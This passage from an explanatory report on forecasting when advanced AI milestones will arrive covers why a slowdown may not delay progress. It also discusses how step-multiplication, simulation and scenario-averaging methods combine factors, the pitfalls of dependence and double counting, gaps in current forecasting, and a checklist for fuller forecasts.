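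### Why progress could continue during a slowdown

A company can use a model for research without releasing it, so delaying a release does not delay the development of a superhuman AI researcher inside the company. It might even speed that up, because the company could run experiments on chips that would have served customers, although it would also lose revenue. Outsiders might not notice this progress. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Evaluators working inside companies would make progress harder to hide, but they couldn't stop it unless someone gave them the power to do so.

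Competition limits how much one company can delay AI progress by slowing down. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic would have reached a milestone one month before anyone else, a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones that milestone by only one month. If another company was already ahead, Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone it at all, unless the others also slow down. Amodei hopes they will. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Endorsing an essay is much easier than delaying a model, though, so those who endorsed it may not slow down themselves.

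A limit on large training runs would also leave researchers free to improve algorithms in small experiments. If they kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year, a company that used the same amount of compute for a year would still triple its effective compute. It could also keep buying chips, then combine them with the better algorithms when the limit ended. This may already have happened by accident at OpenAI, if gw is right that its rapid progress in 2026 was catching up.

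A one-year pause in large training runs might therefore delay a milestone five years away by much less than a year. It would still slow progress somewhat, because some methods only show their value at large scale and researchers would have to work without the models the pause kept them from training. For the delay to be nearly as long as the pause, the pause would also have to cover experiments and internal models and apply to every company near the frontier.

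## How to combine the factors into one forecast

Compute, algorithms, AI's help with research, robots, laws and wars all affect when a milestone arrives. Forecasters usually combine these factors into one probability by multiplying the chances of each step the milestone requires, simulating how the factors affect one another, or averaging over several scenarios. Any of these methods can produce a badly wrong forecast if the forecaster treats related factors as independent.

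### Multiplying the required steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. To meet its definition, AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and must already be in use on a large scale. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't count, and neither would a human-level AI that cost too much for most jobs.

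They list ten steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | More likely than it looked |
| AI that learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Largely achieved where a computer can check the work |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Looks much too low for office work |
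| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | Fast growth so far, with a slowdown likely after 2028 |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open |
| No delay caused by AI itself, such as a warning to stop | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Open |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. The first five alone give about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments cut this by more than half.

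The estimate of running costs has aged worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a human-level AI would have cost about $1 million an hour to run in 2023. They assumed the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. At that price, the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic earn would buy only 100,000 hours of work, about what fifty people do in a year. Customers are plainly getting far more than that. Today's AI can't do every human job, and a system that could might still be expensive, but for the estimate to be right, the missing abilities would have to add an extraordinary amount to the cost.

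The 40% for fast learning reflected a worry that AI might have to learn skilled jobs as people do, through years of practice in which each attempt depends on the last. An AI chef that adjusts the recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred of them any faster than a human chef. AI companies have since avoided this problem in mathematics and programming by training models on huge numbers of tasks at once, but the same problem could still delay AI in kitchens and hospitals.

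Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would do much to speed up its own development before it became transformative. They pointed out that Moore's law showed no jump when engineers began designing chips with software. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against their view.

Suppose a forecaster raises the first three steps to 90%, 90% and 80% and leaves the others unchanged. The result rises from 0.4% to about 7%. Even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would limit it to about 10%. To forecast a superhuman AI researcher, the forecaster could drop the requirement for robots and most of the extra chip production, so the low figure is of little use for forecasting that milestone.

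### Why long chains give small numbers

Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but this is hard to do in practice. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the estimate from prediction markets was 74%. Trump's early wins had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance of passing each later stage was now above 50%.

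The same thing can happen with AI. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is fairly easy to build. Each of five necessary steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is not. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances as if the steps were independent gives 3%. The correct answer is about 30% (0.5 × 0.9⁵), because all five steps will probably succeed if AI is easy to build. Someone who sees the first step succeed should raise the chance of the second from 50% to 82%.

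Yudkowsky also objects that people tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 11%. At 95% each it is 60%, and few people can tell an 80% chance from a 95% one for something that has never happened.

Another objection is that a chain can leave out alternative routes. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report published with Convergence Analysis, describes seven ways that transformative AI could arrive by 2035 and argues that having so many makes an early date more plausible. In one, more compute is enough. In another, AI that automates research keeps progress going when compute growth stalls. Two more rely on a new approach to building AI.

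That is reasonable, but a list of routes can make success look too likely if the routes depend on the same thing. If seven independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). If all seven succeeded or failed together, for example because they all depended on governments allowing the work to continue, the chance would be 10%.

### How well the 0.4% stands up

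Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They say their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips. They also say they used conditional probabilities. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would face more risk of war and regulation.

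As a check, they applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%. They dropped the learning step and gave seven of the other nine steps a probability of 90% or more. The method can therefore produce a moderate forecast, but only with very high input probabilities. The check doesn't show that their inputs for 2043 were right.

The estimates also seem to leave out some dependence between the factors. AI that was cheap to run would need fewer chips, so mass-producing enough of them should be much easier. If the forecaster in the earlier illustration also raised the probability for chips and power from 46% to 90%, the 7% forecast would become 13%. AI that could do research might also help design the robots.

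The order of the steps causes another problem. A war can stop factories from building enough chips and robots to do most human work only if it happens before they finish. The chance of avoiding all five derailments, about 38%, should therefore come first, and the later estimates should assume peace and no strict law. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept in a footnote that a different order might sometimes make more sense. If their 46% for chips already allowed for a war over Taiwan, they counted that risk twice.

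Breaking a forecast into steps can still be reasonable. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, replied to Yudkowsky that its top forecasters did this all the time. The steps also let anyone who rejects the 0.4% forecast identify which number they think is wrong. Three years later, the running-cost estimate looks questionable.

### Simulating how the factors interact

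A simulation replaces the list of steps with equations for how the factors affect one another. The forecaster gives a range of values to each uncertain quantity, such as the compute a milestone needs or how quickly ideas get harder to find. A program picks a value from each range, runs the equations forward and records when the milestone arrives. After thousands of runs, the share in which the milestone arrived by 2030 is the forecast probability that it will arrive by then.

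This method can account for feedback, because AI in one simulated year can speed up research in the next. It can also account for dependence between the factors, which affects the early and late dates differently. Suppose that a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, that compute grows either fourfold or 1.5-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows either threefold or 1.5-fold a year. Each rate has a 50% probability, which is again invented.

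| How the growth rates are related | Milestone within 6 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each is fast or slow independently | 25% | 75% |
| Both are fast or both are slow | 50% | 50% |

If the two rates of progress are independent, a fast one often offsets a slow one, so most of the forecast dates fall in the middle of the range. If a chip shortage would slow both, the milestone takes 5.6 years without a shortage and 17 years with one. A forecaster who ignores this link gives too low a probability to an early date and too high a probability to arrival within ten years.

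However, the answer depends heavily on quantities nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to Cotra's biological estimates can shift her forecast by decades. In Davidson's model, the assumed pace at which AI takes over research tasks largely determines whether progress is gradual or sudden.

Running the simulation more times doesn't fix wrong equations or ranges that are too narrow. The AI Futures Project learned this in 2026, when METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely according to the project's simulations. A forecaster should therefore allow some probability that the model is wrong, which requires a way to combine different models.

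### Averaging over scenarios

The simplest way to combine the factors is to extend the earlier average, which covered the chances with and without a slowdown, to more scenarios. Each scenario contributes its weight multiplied by the chance of reaching the milestone in that scenario. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Milestone by 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
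| Fast feedback, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| Steady trend | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Deliberate slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 58% |

If the forecaster moves 20 points of weight from fast feedback to deliberate slowdown, the total falls to 42% (18 + 20 + 4). Raising the chance under the steady trend from 50% to 60% adds only 4 points. In this example, people who disagree about the date should therefore argue about politics and feedback before the exact trend.

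The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Overlap is a risk because fast progress makes governments more likely to step in. For example, a future in which AI speeds up research and a government then stops it could fit two scenarios. It belongs under deliberate slowdown, because the slowdown determines the date.

This example also leaves out the possibility that present methods stop improving. Sarma and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. If the forecaster moves 10 percentage points of probability from the steady trend to a plateau with a 5% chance of the milestone by 2030, the total falls from 58% to 53.5%.

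Sarma and colleagues sort experts into those who think scaling up present methods is enough, those who think new methods will be needed, and those who expect the economy to change slowly. Fast research and slow economic change can happen together, so these groups don't work as three separate scenarios.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

Forecasters should change the weights as new evidence arrives, but they can easily double count it. Suppose a forecaster learns that compute, algorithms, AI revenue and benchmark scores have all grown faster than expected, and that each of these facts is twice as likely under fast feedback as under either of the other scenarios.

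If the four facts were independent, together they would multiply the odds of fast feedback by 16, raising its weight from 40% to 91% and the chance of the milestone by 2030 from 58% to 85%. If all four had a single cause, they would only double the odds, raising the weight to 57% and the chance of the milestone to 67%.

The facts are related, since revenue pays for compute, and compute and algorithms raise benchmark scores. But benchmark scores could rise without customers finding the AI any more useful, so revenue adds some information. The right answer is therefore between 67% and 85%. To judge where, the forecaster can ask how surprising the revenue would be to someone who already knew the other three facts.

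Agreement between forecasters raises the same problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders borrow an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. The president should believe 70% if all ten have read the same file, but should be much more confident if they have separate evidence. Starting from even odds, two advisers with separate evidence would justify 84%.

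AI forecasters rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent forecasters. Sarma and colleagues treat the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it, but the people behind these forecasts saw the same new AI models come out. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. They add that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their spending and their forecasts are not separate evidence.

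### What current methods lack

The most basic gap is that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI, because it will arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years and giving more weight to the people who do well. They cite an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Success on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead.

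The field also has few independent forecasting models. Small teams built the most influential ones, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or find their errors. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with climate science, where large groups have spent decades building and comparing models. They want outsiders to rerun the main AI forecasting models, vary the assumptions and look for conditions in which the predictions fail.

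Besides becoming saturated, benchmarks can be unreliable if a model or its developer has already seen the questions. In one study, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option on a popular general knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a high score. Sarma and colleagues want independent evaluators to keep writing new questions and hold some of them back from publication.

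No tested model connects what AI can do to how quickly the economy changes. There is also no regularly updated set of indicators that would give early warning of a sudden acceleration. Annual reports are too infrequent to provide that warning, since four companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. METR's work inside Anthropic is a start toward such indicators, but it covered only one company for eleven weeks.

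Forecasts are also less useful to governments than they could be. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues prefer forecasts of what would happen under each policy, along with observations that should make people reconsider. They suggest that longer timelines would need revising if AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automated more than half of AI research. By November 2026, AI was completing tasks lasting about a week, and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's research.

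### A checklist for a fuller forecast

A forecast that gives only a year omits most of what readers need to check it. The invented examples in this table show how specific each statement should be.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it. The forecast is 55% by the end of 2030. |
| Inputs | Compute grows fourfold a year until 2028 and 1.5-fold after that. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year until 2028. |
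| Dependence among inputs | When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. Revenue and benchmark scores count as one piece of evidence. |
| Feedback | AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast now and between two and four times as fast by 2028. |
| Bottlenecks | Compute for experiments and AI's skill at choosing research directions matter most. Robots don't matter for this milestone. |
| Political conditions | There is a 20% chance that a law or agreement delays the milestone by at least a year. Without one, the forecast would be 65%. |
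| Evidence that would change it | If the time horizon takes more than seven months to double, the forecast falls to 45%. If AI leads half of the research at two companies, it rises to 70%. |
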